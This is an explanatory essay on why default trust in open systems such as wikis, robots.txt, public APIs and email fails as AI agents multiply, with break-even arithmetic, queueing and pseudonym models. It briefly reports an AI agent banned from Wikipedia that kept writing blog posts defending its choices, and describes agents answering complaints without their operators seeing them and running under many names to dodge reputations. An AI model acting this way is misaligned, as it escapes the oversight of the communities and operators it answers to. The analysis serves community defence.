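# When default trust toward AI agents stops working as they multiply

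## What is default trust, and why did it work in small communities?

Default trust means accepting an action from an unknown participant without checking it first, and correcting it afterwards if it proves harmful. Much of the internet relies on it. Strangers edit encyclopedias, add meetings to other people's calendars and query public databases, usually without anyone checking first. A system is open by default if anyone may read, write or submit unless they have been specifically barred. A system can be open by default without using default trust. Most open source software projects, for example, let anyone propose a change, but someone with authority over the project reads it before it becomes part of the software.

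People designed many of these systems for other people, or for simple programs that their authors monitored. AI agents have now begun to participate too. How far default trust can extend to them depends on why it originally worked.

### Three open systems

A calendar that automatically accepts any invitation is an example of default trust. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can add a meeting to it, and the entry appears before she has looked at it. This makes sense if most people who have her address have some reason to meet her, if each sends only a few invitations, and if she will notice a wrong one before it causes a problem.

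A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. Ward Cunningham, the programmer who invented it, made openness a design principle, which WackoWiki's *The Wiki Concept* describes as letting any reader edit a page they find incomplete or badly organised. According to notes on his talk, *Keynote at Wikimania 2005* (2005), he had read conference papers on voting people in or out of an inner circle and on who should be allowed to do what. He figured that people could fake all of that, and decided to "let everybody do everything" and see whether the site lasted six months. The first wiki therefore had no membership or permission checks, partly because Cunningham doubted their value. It relied on conventions that, as he told Venners in *Exploring with Wiki*, were "all in the minds of the users" and nowhere in the software. He thought this suited a trusting community, but that a company unwilling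 to trust its own employees to maintain a website needed something else.

The third case is a public API, through which programs request data or actions from a service. In November 2024 Wikimedia's *Access policy* set no fixed limit on requests to the API, although Wikimedia has since introduced limits. The policy asked callers to identify their program, preferably with contact details, and to wait for one request to finish before sending the next. Wikimedia might block a program that endangered the service. A help page for the software behind Wikipedia, which OpenStreetMap Wiki reproduces, recommended "a reasonable number of calls" and told anyone planning a great many to contact the administrators first. Such advice works only if callers read it, have some idea of how much load a server can handle, and want to stay on good terms with the people who run it.

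### Good faith and robots.txt

Wikipedia's "assume good faith" guideline defines good faith as the assumption that people are not deliberately trying to hurt the project, even when their actions are harmful. This rests on the factual claim that most people try to help. According to the guideline, if that were untrue, the project would be "doomed from the beginning".

The assumption of good faith covers only motives. If an editor uploads a picture, other editors assume the uploader meant to respect copyright, but they may still delete the picture if the paperwork is inadequate. Editors also don't have to keep assuming good faith when there is obvious evidence against it, such as vandalism. Newcomers get extra patience, on the theory that they break rules they don't yet understand and that most will accept the rules once they see the reasons for them.

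A similar case on the web, from 1994, involved robots, programs that followed links from page to page. So few people ran robots in that period that Putz (1993), in *WWW robots should be identified*, could ask all of them to post their robots' addresses to a mailing list. He wanted to tell robots from readers in the logs of his server at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory. Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote.

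In February 1994 Martijn Koster, who ran a server that robots often visited, proposed a remedy on the same list. Koster (1994), in *Important*, reported that "the major robot writers are in favour of this idea" and saw no fundamental problems. The remedy was robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. Each record in the file names a robot, or uses an asterisk to cover all robots without their own record, and lists the parts of the site that the robot should not visit. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994) states that nobody enforces these requests and that where the file is missing or empty "all robots will consider themselves welcome", so sites are open to robots by default.

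By July 1994, most robots in operation either used the robots.txt file or would soon, as their authors had promised, according to Koster's *ANNOUNCE* (1994). The format has hardly changed since, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, made it a proposed standard only in 2022, according to Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025). A voluntary rule could work in 1994 because most of the people who had to follow it had helped agree on it.

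### Why openness cost so little

Goldman, in *Assuming Good Faith Online* (2024), describes the setting in which such habits formed. Until the early 1990s, a US National Science Foundation rule restricted commercial activity on much of the internet, so most users came from universities, government agencies or the military. Because there were few users, misbehaviour promised little money or fame. Users had a fair chance of knowing one another and meeting again, and others could trace much of what they did back to them. Goldman also notes that 94% of respondents to one 1994 survey of web users were men, and that conduct that felt normal to such a uniform group could have excluded or harmed people unlike them.

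Five conditions made it easy for small communities to stay open: acting took effort, people kept the same names, damage was easy to undo, members learned the norms, and people could reach whoever was responsible. None of these conditions required screening people before they could act. Contributors to MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, called this general approach "soft security". They trusted people at first, confident that the good would overwhelm the occasional bad, and relied on other members to notice and limit the damage.

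Effort limits volume. Someone who wants to deface a hundred pages has to open, change and save each one, and few people care enough to do that. A commenter on MeatballWiki's *Why does Wiki work, when there is no protection against vandalism?* observed that edit pages loaded so slowly that vandalism would be no fun. Designers can also slow editing on purpose, for instance with a useless "thank you" page after every edit. Programs work quickly, so robot authors needed conventions to slow them down. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) pointed out that a robot could handle hundreds of documents a minute, and asked for one a minute or, better, one every five minutes. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) noted that accepted practice was by then to wait at least 30 seconds between requests, which limits a robot to 2,880 requests to a site per day.

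People who keep the same name have a reputation to lose. Goldman writes that many early internet users followed community norms to build a reputation, which is only worth doing for someone who expects to return under the same name. A pseudonym that is easy to create and abandon removes that incentive. But wikis never relied on names alone, since many let people edit without giving one.

Wikis could allow anonymous editors because their software keeps old versions of each page. A reader can restore a wrecked page without knowing who wrecked it, often in less time than the wrecking took, and a vandal gains little if the damage disappears within minutes. The MeatballWiki contributors recommended delaying irreversible actions so that other members could look first. Reversibility varies a good deal between the three open systems above. The calendar's owner can delete a false meeting but cannot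 recover the hour if she turned up for it, and a server cannot recover the computing time it used on a pointless query.

Undoing damage also takes people. The owner of a wiki for players of the game Computer Harpoon told MeatballWiki's readers how spammers found the site. Only a dozen or so of its few hundred registered users were helping out, and the owner and one colleague spent more than an hour a day on cleaning. Eventually they restricted the wiki to users they had individually authorised. The community had few members, but anyone on the internet could reach its wiki, and the number of people who can reach an open system matters at least as much as the number who belong to it.

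A norm is an unwritten or loosely written rule that members of a community follow and enforce among themselves. A large share of harm comes from ignorance, and norms restrain it. Explaining a custom to a newcomer takes a few minutes and may prevent years of the same mistake. The newcomer can later explain it to others. When newcomers began to arrive in large numbers, the internet's longtime users wrote some of their customs down. *RFC 1855*, the "Netiquette Guidelines" of 1995, offered a minimum set of behaviours meant to bring new users into the culture quickly.

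Being able to reach the person responsible matters because a complaint can stop a problem at its source. Koster's 1993 guidelines are mostly about this. He asked robot authors to name the robot, attach an email address to its requests, announce it before running it, and stay logged in while it ran so that people could reach them. If they went away for the weekend, they were to suspend it. Koster described a robot run from a London college in January 1994 that supplied neither a name nor an address, so server owners could not find out who ran it. He also described the RBSE-Spider, a December 1993 robot whose writers they could find and talk to.

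Not everyone on MeatballWiki accepted the argument for soft security. One contributor had run an open wireless hotspot in a coffee shop and reported no trouble apart from a few badly behaved kids. Another, Sean Kleinjung, replied that a few such kids may be enough to destroy what one is protecting, and that in many situations good behaviour 99% of the time is not enough. His objection is sound, since default trust suits places where one stranger can do little damage or where others can repair it.

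### Open access and the governed commons

Economists and political scientists have a longer-running version of this debate, about pastures and fisheries. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined herdsmen sharing a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and one more animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 1.5 worth of damage to the pasture. The owner gains 1 and bears 0.15 in damage, so he comes out 0.85 ahead, although the group loses 0.5. Every herdsman reasons the same way, so Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

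The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that this describes only one kind of sharing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the distinction. Under open access, anyone may take from the resource and no rule limits how much. In a governed commons, a bounded community makes and applies its own rules, and Ostrom documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that had lasted this way, some for centuries. From these cases she drew eight design principles. Three of them bear most directly on online systems:

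- *Boundaries.* It is clear what the shared resource is and who may use it.
- *Monitoring.* The people who watch over the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
- *Graduated sanctions.* Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.

The other five concern fair shares of burdens and benefits, a say in changing the rules, easy ways to settle disputes, freedom from outside interference, and layers of organisation for larger systems. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) also reviews experiments in which just letting participants communicate reduced overharvesting, contrary to the predictions of game theory.

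Hardin later drew a similar line between "managed" and "unmanaged" commons in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He accepted that an unmanaged commons can work while there is plenty for everyone. He also thought that group size matters, citing the Hutterites, a religious farming people in North America who hold goods in common. Below about 150 members, he wrote, shame is enough to keep a colony's members contributing, and above that it loses its force. One such group cannot establish a threshold for websites, but lasting names depend on the same mechanism.

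A wiki can run short of server capacity and of the labour needed to check and maintain its pages, even though reading a page does not use it up as grazing uses up a pasture. This is why Ostrom and her colleague Charlotte Hess extended the theory to knowledge. An open wiki has no boundary, since anyone may edit, but it does have monitoring, through the public record of changes, and graduated sanctions, which run from a friendly reminder to a block. The robots.txt arrangement had no sanctions, but for a while it had something close to a boundary, because so few people could write a robot.

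### How agents differ from newcomers and older bots

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions online, such as browsing, editing or sending messages, with little human direction at each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can be asked to answer for it. A bot is any program that acts automatically on a website or service, so an agent is one kind of bot. Older bots carry out steps that a programmer set in advance. One might fix a common misspelling on thousands of wiki pages, but it doesn't choose topics to write about. An agent can take a loose instruction and work out what to do. After Wikipedia's editors banned one agent in 2026, it published blog posts about the articles it had written. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the sentence "I chose them" from those posts, though an agent's own account is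 weak evidence of how it picked its topics.

A human newcomer spends time on every edit. An older bot can edit with almost no further human effort once it exists, but somebody has to program it for each kind of task. An agent can write an article, answer an objection and fill in a form without new programming for any of them, and it does not tire. In Reporters' Lab (2026), the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu described agents as able to run "24 hours per day" and to cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor, even one who uses AI to write. This is an experienced editor's judgement of what is possible and is not based on measurement.

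Names also work differently for agents. A human newcomer may use a pseudonym, but one person is behind it, with limited time and usually some wish to be liked. Koster wanted every robot to carry a fixed name, and Wikipedia has a process for approving bots. An agent can also keep a fixed name, but its operator can run many copies under different names, or replace the model behind an account without changing its name. The account's record may then be a poor guide to what it will do next.

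Whether damage can be undone depends on the system, not on who caused it, but some editors' damage takes more work to find. An older bot that goes wrong tends to make the same mistake everywhere, so one search can find all of it. A newcomer's mistakes vary, but there are few of them. An agent can make many edits that are all different, so someone may have to read them one at a time.

An agent can take in a guideline about community norms in seconds. A newcomer takes longer, and older bots couldn't do it at all. But an agent may start its next session with no record of a correction unless its operator has given it some form of memory or added the rule to its instructions. A newcomer will probably remember a correction days later, and an older bot's programmer can remember it and change the code.

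The last difference is who answers a complaint. A message to a newcomer reaches the person who acted, and a message to the address on one of Koster's robots reached the person who could switch it off. An agent can answer for itself, politely and at length, without its operator ever seeing the complaint. Koster asked robot authors to stay at the machine while their robots ran, but a large part of an agent's appeal is that its operator can leave it unattended.

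## When does accepting strangers' contributions unchecked stop paying?

A community that receives a contribution from a stranger, whether a person or an unattended agent, can accept it unchecked, check it first or refuse it. The best choice depends mainly on how many contributions are bad, how much harm a bad one does and how much work a check takes. Simple arithmetic shows when default trust stops being worthwhile.

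### A break-even model

Suppose that a good contribution brings the community a benefit b, a bad one does harm d, and checking one costs c. A share p of all contributions are bad. Nobody can tell which ones without checking, and a check always gives the right answer. The community can follow one of three policies, with these average results per contribution:

- *Accept everything.* The community gains b on the good contributions and loses d on the bad ones, which comes to (1 − p)b − pd.
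- *Check everything.* It keeps the good contributions, rejects the bad ones and pays for every check, which comes to (1 − p)b − c.
- *Close.* It takes nothing from strangers and gets 0.

Accepting and checking bring in the same good contributions, so they differ only in their downsides. Accepting causes pd in harm and checking takes c in labour, so accepting is better as long as p is below c/d. Checking is better than closing as long as the good contributions are worth more than the labour of finding them, or (1 − p)b > c, which means p must be below 1 − c/b.

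Suppose a good contribution is worth 10 minutes of volunteers' time (b = 10), a bad one does 40 minutes' worth of damage (d = 40), and checking one takes 4 minutes (c = 4). Accepting everything is then best while fewer than 10% of contributions are bad, checking is best from 10% to 60%, and closing to strangers is best above that. At 60%, checking ten contributions takes 40 minutes, which equals the total value of the four good ones.

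| Share bad | Accept everything | Check everything | Close | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 | Accept |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 0 | Accept or check |
| 20% | 0 | 4 | 0 | Check |
| 40% | −10 | 2 | 0 | Check |
| 60% | −20 | 0 | 0 | Check or close |
| 70% | −25 | −1 | 0 | Close |

Factories have used the c/d threshold for decades. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, describes a rule that the quality expert W. E. Deming published in 1986. Under this rule, a factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective one through. If the share of defective parts is higher than the result, the factory inspects every part. Otherwise, it inspects none.

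Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses the same three options for readers of scientific papers, who can trust a paper, verify it or ignore it. He also shows that checking is never the best policy once c, the effort of a check, reaches bd/(b + d), whatever the share of bad contributions. With the numbers above, this limit is 8, twice the effort assumed for a check. Beyond that limit, the community should close when more than 20% of contributions are bad and otherwise accept them unchecked.

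Easy reversal lowers d, the harm from a bad contribution, so default trust remains the best policy even when more contributions are bad. That harm includes the damage a bad contribution does while it stands, the work of finding and undoing it, and whatever nobody can undo. If a wiki's page history cuts d from 40 to 8, accepting everything is best until half of all contributions are bad. If it cuts d to 5, checking is never the best option, and accepting everything is best until two thirds are bad. A d of 400, by contrast, lowers the threshold to 1%. This fits the different habits of wikis and software projects, since a project can remove a bad change from its own code in seconds but can't remove it from the computers of people who have already installed it.

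Agents can raise d even when a system's software hasn't changed, because their varied mistakes take longer to find. If the extra reading doubles d from 8 to 16, the wiki's threshold falls from 50% to 25%.

### What the model leaves out

Reviewers miss some bad contributions. If they catch only 80% of them, checking is better than accepting everything only when more than 12.5% of contributions are bad, and better than closing to strangers only when less than about 33% are. With perfect review, that upper limit would be 60%. Imperfect review therefore weakens the case for staying open most when many contributions are bad.

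The harm is also hard to estimate. Baudin's blog calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" except for the cost of accepting a defective part, most of which is damage to the company's reputation. An average can hide rare disasters too. If one bad contribution in a hundred does harm of 4,000 instead of 40, the average harm roughly doubles and the threshold for default trust falls from 10% to about 5%.

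A community that accepts everything may not know its own p. It could estimate p by checking a random sample, though sampling does little to keep bad contributions out. The blog gives the example of a supplier who has delivered three defective parts in a million and sends 1,000 parts a day. Inspecting 260 of a day's parts raises the chance that the rest are free of defects only from 99.6% to 99.7%. Sampling is more useful for detecting new problems. With such a good record, a single defective part suggests that the supplier's process has changed, and the blog advises inspecting everything until the problem is solved. An open community could likewise accept contributions by default and sample some of them to notice when the share of bad ones rises.

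The model also treats all contributors alike, though most communities know some of them. In Kuhle's version, each author has a reputation, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Readers trust authors with high reputations, ignore those with low ones and check the ones in between. With the numbers used here, a community would trust anyone whose contributions are bad less than 10% of the time, and would check an unknown newcomer if newcomers in general did worse than that. This works only if names reliably link contributors to their past work.

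Finally, closing does more harm than the model accounts for, because some strangers whose first contributions are worthless would have learned the norms and become regular members. This is a reason to tolerate a somewhat higher share of bad contributions from people than from agents that won't remember a correction.

### When contributions outnumber reviews

So far we have assumed that each check takes the same effort, however many the community needs. In practice, a community has a limited review capacity, the number of submissions it can check in a given time. Suppose its reviewers can together check an average of 20 submissions a day, working through them one at a time in the order they arrive. Submissions arrive at random, and the time each one takes to check varies. The standard formula for a single queue gives the average time from arrival to decision, in days, as 1/(20 − arrivals per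 day).

The average delay is 0.1 day at 10 arrivals a day, 0.2 at 15, 0.5 at 18 and a full day at 19. It grows this fast because arrivals are uneven. A busy day leaves work behind, and the reviewers can clear it only with their spare capacity, which is one item a day at 19 arrivals. At 20 they have no spare capacity, and the backlog has no stable level. At 30 the backlog grows by 10 items a day and reaches 300 after a month.

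Submissions increase with the number of agents, but the number of human reviewers doesn't. If each agent submits one item every two days, 20 agents produce 10 items a day, which the reviewers can handle easily, and 60 agents produce 30. The reviewers would see little sign of trouble until they were close to capacity. With 30 agents, the delay would still be only 0.2 day, but ten more agents would use up all the spare capacity. This can happen even if the agents do good work, because a reviewer has to read a submission to know that it is good.

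*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. During the study period, pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. These contributors were employees whom the company could train or dismiss, whereas an open project has less control over who submits and how much.

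*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the number of claims arriving, times the effort of checking each one, divided by the community's capacity. When this ratio rises above one, reviewers have to choose what to check. The ratio would be 1.5 for the community with 30 arrivals a day. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) relates such overload to a drop in the effort of producing papers. Science has always had unreliable papers, but peer review could filter them because the work of producing one limited their number. AI has greatly reduced that work without making checking correspondingly easier.

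When reviewers have no time left, the community has to accept or refuse the remaining contributions unchecked. Suppose 30% of contributions are bad. The 20 that reviewers check each day bring in an average of 3 each, or 60 in total. Accepting the other 10 unchecked would lose 50 of that 60, so the community should refuse them. If only 15% were bad, accepting them would gain 25. The break-even point is 20%, the same as when checking isn't worth the effort.

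Kuhle reaches the same result for scientific papers. As papers get easier to write, the number that readers can verify stays the same, so the verified share shrinks towards zero. In the limit, readers decide by reputation alone. With the numbers used here, they would accept unchecked papers from any established author who is right more than 80% of the time and ignore everyone else, including unknown authors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that businesses will use agents' work without waiting for people to check it, because automation keeps getting cheaper and expert checking does not.

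Default trust also creates a queue, because somebody has to correct the bad contributions afterwards. If 5% are bad and the community can repair 20 a day, it can handle up to 400 contributions a day, or fewer if finding the bad ones also takes time. Beyond that, unrepaired damage accumulates. Each bad contribution also stays in place longer and does more harm, so d rises and the community can tolerate a smaller share of bad contributions.

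Capacity may shrink under load, because most reviewers are volunteers. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, point out that journals don't pay reviewers, so they can't raise wages to attract more when they run short. In their models, extra submissions strain reviewers, strained reviewers make more mistakes, and those mistakes encourage authors to submit more. If this also happens in open communities, a rise in volume will raise p too, because people with poor work will have a better chance of getting it accepted.

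*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models how making research easier to produce can drive reviewers away. Researchers know the quality of their own work, but the journal's editor sees only how ambitious it is. Ambition helps the editor tell strong researchers from weak ones as long as it is hard to imitate. As imitation gets easier, the editor must either demand still more ambitious work, which takes longer to review, or stop trying to tell them apart. Reviewers' time then goes to weaker work on average. Because reviewers volunteer time according to how much their reviewing contributes to science, they offer less. Past some point, verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. In the model, easier production doesn't cause this harm when the editor can observe quality directly.

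### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Reputation could spare reviewers much of this work, but not where contributors can escape a bad record by easily taking a new name, called a cheap pseudonym. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation a community can sustain when its members can do this.

In their model, a large population plays a game in rounds. Each round pairs the players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After every round, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one who has taken a new name.

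Suppose first that players cannot change names. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with players in good standing, and cheats anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if still playing. As long as no more than half the players leave each round, players don't gain on average by breaking the rule, so everyone cooperates.

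This no longer works if players can get new names for free. A player can cheat for the same gain of 1, then avoid the punishment by dropping the name and coming back as a newcomer, whom the others treat well.

The community could instead punish everyone, so that once one player cheats, all players cheat from then on. Fear of this would keep perfectly rational and careful players honest. But in a large population, someone will eventually cheat by mistake or because they enjoy causing trouble, and cooperation will then end for everyone. Friedman and Resnick therefore looked for an arrangement that could survive occasional mistakes and a few malicious players.

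"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" describes an arrangement in which newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player is sometimes allowed to cheat. Newcomers accept this because it earns them an established name. Anyone who cheats outside the rules has to take a new name and start over as a newcomer, so players have a reason to keep a good name.

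The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer's first round is then worth about −0.05 on average, and an established player's round about 1.06. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name therefore gets 1.11 less in the next round. Since there is a 90% chance they are still in the game by then, their expected loss is 1, the same as the gain from cheating.

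This arrangement yields an average of about 0.95 per player per round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better when the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than 30% of players leave each round. They first show that established players must do better than newcomers by a certain margin, because otherwise players would gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. They then show that letting established players gain at newcomers' expense creates that margin with the least loss of value.

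When people can easily take new names, stable cooperation requires treating all newcomers with suspicion, including the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies where one member, supposedly a 15-year-old mother, turned out to have made up her story. Members began checking that people really were such parents, and the suspicious atmosphere put some newcomers off.

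Two remedies in the paper would let a community trust newcomers again. One is an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people with little money. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which a trusted intermediary issues to each person only once per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary cannot tell which name belongs to whom. People remain pseudonymous but cannot start again with a clean record.

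The model gives each player one name at a time, which doesn't fit agents well. On a wiki, the dues might be a month of small, supervised edits. This takes a person many evenings, but an operator could have agents do it under 50 names at once with little extra attention. The operator could then misuse one established name and still have 49. Dues that consist of time-consuming, tedious work deter agents much less than they deter people, and raising them enough to deter agents would drive away most human newcomers.

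### One party under many names

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied this problem in networks of computers that store each other's files or share out calculations. Such networks protect themselves by giving several computers the same job, which gives no protection if one party secretly controls all of them. Douceur argued that a large network cannot rule this out in practice without a trusted authority to link each identity to one real participant.

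Without an authority to certify identities, a computer can test an identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for it. A direct test must require something that one party could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But participants have unequal resources, so if the test is easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, a party with 1,000 times that computer's power can pass it 1,000 times. The tests must also take place simultaneously. Otherwise, even a weak computer can pass repeatedly under different names by reusing the same resources.

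Vouching has similar problems. If five vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, a party that controls five accepted identities can admit as many false ones as it wants. If honest members don't coordinate the timing of their tests, an attacker needs no special resources. It can divide 100 honest members into 20 groups of five and show each group a different identity at a different time, which gives it 20 identities with five vouchers each.

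Preventing all this would require all participants to have nearly equal resources and to be tested at the same time across the whole network. Where members vouch for others, the number who must vouch for each one would also have to exceed the number of dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. The authority can be implicit, however. Some of the networks he examined identified computers by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocates them, perhaps without their designers realising it. A website that allows one account per phone number depends on phone companies in the same way, and the limit protects it only to the extent that extra numbers are hard to get.

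Unlike these networks, a wiki or software project has administrators who could act as the authority, but they would have to tie accounts to something scarce, which most open systems chose not to do. Without that, a rate limit (a cap on how many actions one participant may take in a given time) restrains only people who use one account. Under a limit of five submissions a day per account, someone with 100 accounts can make 500. Votes and endorsements also become unreliable, since ten approving accounts may belong to one operator.

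### Three failure conditions

Default trust can therefore stop working for three reasons:

- *Bad share.* The share of bad contributions rises above c/d, so that checking becomes cheaper than repairing the harm. If nobody has time to check, the threshold is b/(b + d).
- *Review capacity.* More contributions need checking or repair than people can handle, however good most of them are.
- *Free identities.* Participants can replace or multiply their names at little cost, in a system that relies on reputations, votes or limits for each account.

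A wiki that lets anyone edit anonymously loses little from free identities alone if it can undo damage quickly. But free identities make the other two conditions more likely. Contributors who can escape a bad record have less reason to avoid bad work, and someone who can open 100 accounts can fill a review queue even if each account has a limit on submissions.

The main reply is that AI can also review contributions. If AI assistance raised review capacity from 20 items a day to 100, the community that receives 30 a day would decide on each in about 20 minutes on average, counting all 24 hours of the day. Checking would also be worthwhile more often if it took less effort. If c fell from 4 to 1, checking would be the best policy whenever between 2.5% and 90% of contributions were bad. Achim's model likewise predicts more reviewing and more verified knowledge when checking technology improves.

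Yet the same technology makes contributions easier to produce. In Kuhle's model, readers check a wider range of authors only if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. If both halve, twice as many papers arrive, each takes half as long to check, and the same share goes unchecked. The reply therefore depends on whether checking gets easier faster than writing does, which may differ between kinds of work. It often takes a program far less time to test whether new code runs than it would take anyone to write that code, whereas checking a historical claim may mean finding a source that is not online.

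An AI reviewer may also share the contributor's mistakes. Kuhle cites a 2025 comparison by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A reviewer built on a model similar to the contributor's would tend to miss the contributor's most common errors. Because new names are free, an operator can also keep submitting under different ones. If an AI reviewer independently misses each bad contribution 10% of the time, someone who submits 20 different bad ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

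Companies already rely on AI review a good deal, and only 1% of the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had no experience of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly. That is encouraging, but many defects don't lead to a reversal, and these contributors had no reason to slip something past the reviewer.

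*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that when a person is accountable for the result, someone must also verify the AI's checks, so human attention still limits how much can be reviewed. It proposes rationing that attention by capping the review work admitted in each period and charging submitters who exceed their allowance. Because the charge is tied to a submitter's identity, it would work only where one submitter cannot pose as many.

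## How did email and earlier online communities cope with spam and newcomers?

Email ran into all three failure conditions in the 1990s. Spam, or unwanted bulk messages, arrived in volumes nobody could check by hand, from senders who switched addresses whenever they were blocked. Email is still open by default, since anyone can write to a stranger without asking first. But default trust has largely ended, because the big mail services now automatically check messages before they reach an inbox.

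### How mail servers closed

Email travels between servers by SMTP, which Jonathan Postel defined in 1982. At the time, according to CircleID's history of the protocol, the organisations on the internet were few enough to recognise one another. Connections were unreliable, so most of them helped each other by running open relays, servers that forwarded mail for anyone. If a user's own server broke down, another could send the message.

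Around 1997, Cyber Promotions began sending advertisements on a massive scale, according to *The return of the open relays* (2013) by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks sources of spam. Administrators around the world blocked the company's servers, so it sent its advertisements through other companies' open relays instead. It put many thousands of messages through each relay, often saturating the owner's internet connection and leaving the owner's staff with hours of cleanup. Because it kept changing relays, administrators couldn't block them in advance.

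Several groups responded with shared blocklists. When they saw spam coming from a server and tests showed that it was an open relay, they added its address to a list that other mail servers checked automatically. Those servers then refused all mail from the relay, including its owner's legitimate messages. This warned the relay's administrator and gave them a reason to fix the problem. Meanwhile, developers of mail software changed the default settings so that new servers forwarded mail only for their own users.

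In *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, Hoffman (2002) measured how quickly this happened. He repeatedly drew random samples of 500 mail servers from the addresses on an industry association's mailing lists and tried to send a message through each one.

| Date of test | Servers that forwarded the message |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% |
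| August 2002 | 0.4% |

Spam increased significantly in the last 18 months of this period, and Hoffman concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. His figures can't establish that, because subscribers to a mail association's lists probably had better-run servers than most. Spamhaus also estimates that 200,000 to 250,000 open relays were still active in 2002, plenty for a spammer who needs only a few at a time.

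Closing the relays did not end spam. During 2003, spammers moved to other insecure servers and then to computers they had infected with viruses. Some spammers later returned to open relays. In 2012 and 2013, Spamhaus listed about 4,000 open relays, most of which existed because badly configured firewalls and security devices made outside mail appear to come from inside the organisation.

### Why spam pays

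Content filters, which classify messages by what they contain, led to a similar contest. Spammers began to vary the text of every message automatically and to send more messages. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day. They decided that the best way to measure spam was "to be a spammer", because they wanted to find out how many people had to respond for spamming to be worthwhile.

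The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of infected computers under someone else's control. Storm's master servers gave the orders, its workers sent the spam, and its proxies passed orders and reports between them. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies, and changed some of the orders passing through so that the spam linked to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They argued that the experiment could only reduce harm, because the same people would have received the same spam anyway. Their copy of an online pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping basket but returned an error when they tried to check out.

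Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers received orders to send 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, or 24%, and filters then removed most of these. In the researchers' test accounts, about one in 15,000 of the emails sent reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. The pharmacy site had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails.

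A campaign makes money if the average profit per message is higher than the cost of sending it. Advertising by post costs at least $250 per thousand letters, so it needs a fairly high response rate, and the researchers cite an average of 2.15%. Spam can be profitable at a far lower rate. If each pharmacy purchase earned the spammer $50, the 28 purchases would bring in $1,400, enough to cover sending costs of up to about $4 per million emails.

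Renting a botnet could cost much more than that. *Spamalytics* cites an estimated retail price of just under $80 per million emails, at which this campaign would have cost nearly $28,000 and lost money. Such a campaign makes more sense for someone who already controls the infected computers, whose owners unknowingly pay for the electricity and internet connection. Slides from a talk on the paper put the experiment's share of Storm's output at roughly 1.5%. If the rest did equally well, the whole botnet would have produced nearly 1,900 purchases in under four weeks, worth about $93,000 at $50 each. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 visitors, some of whom might not have completed the payment.

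Storm also used spam to grow. Of 83.7 million emails about a fake electronic postcard, 316, or about one in 265,000, led the recipient to run a program from the linked site. The researchers' version was harmless, but the real one would have added the recipient's computer to the botnet.

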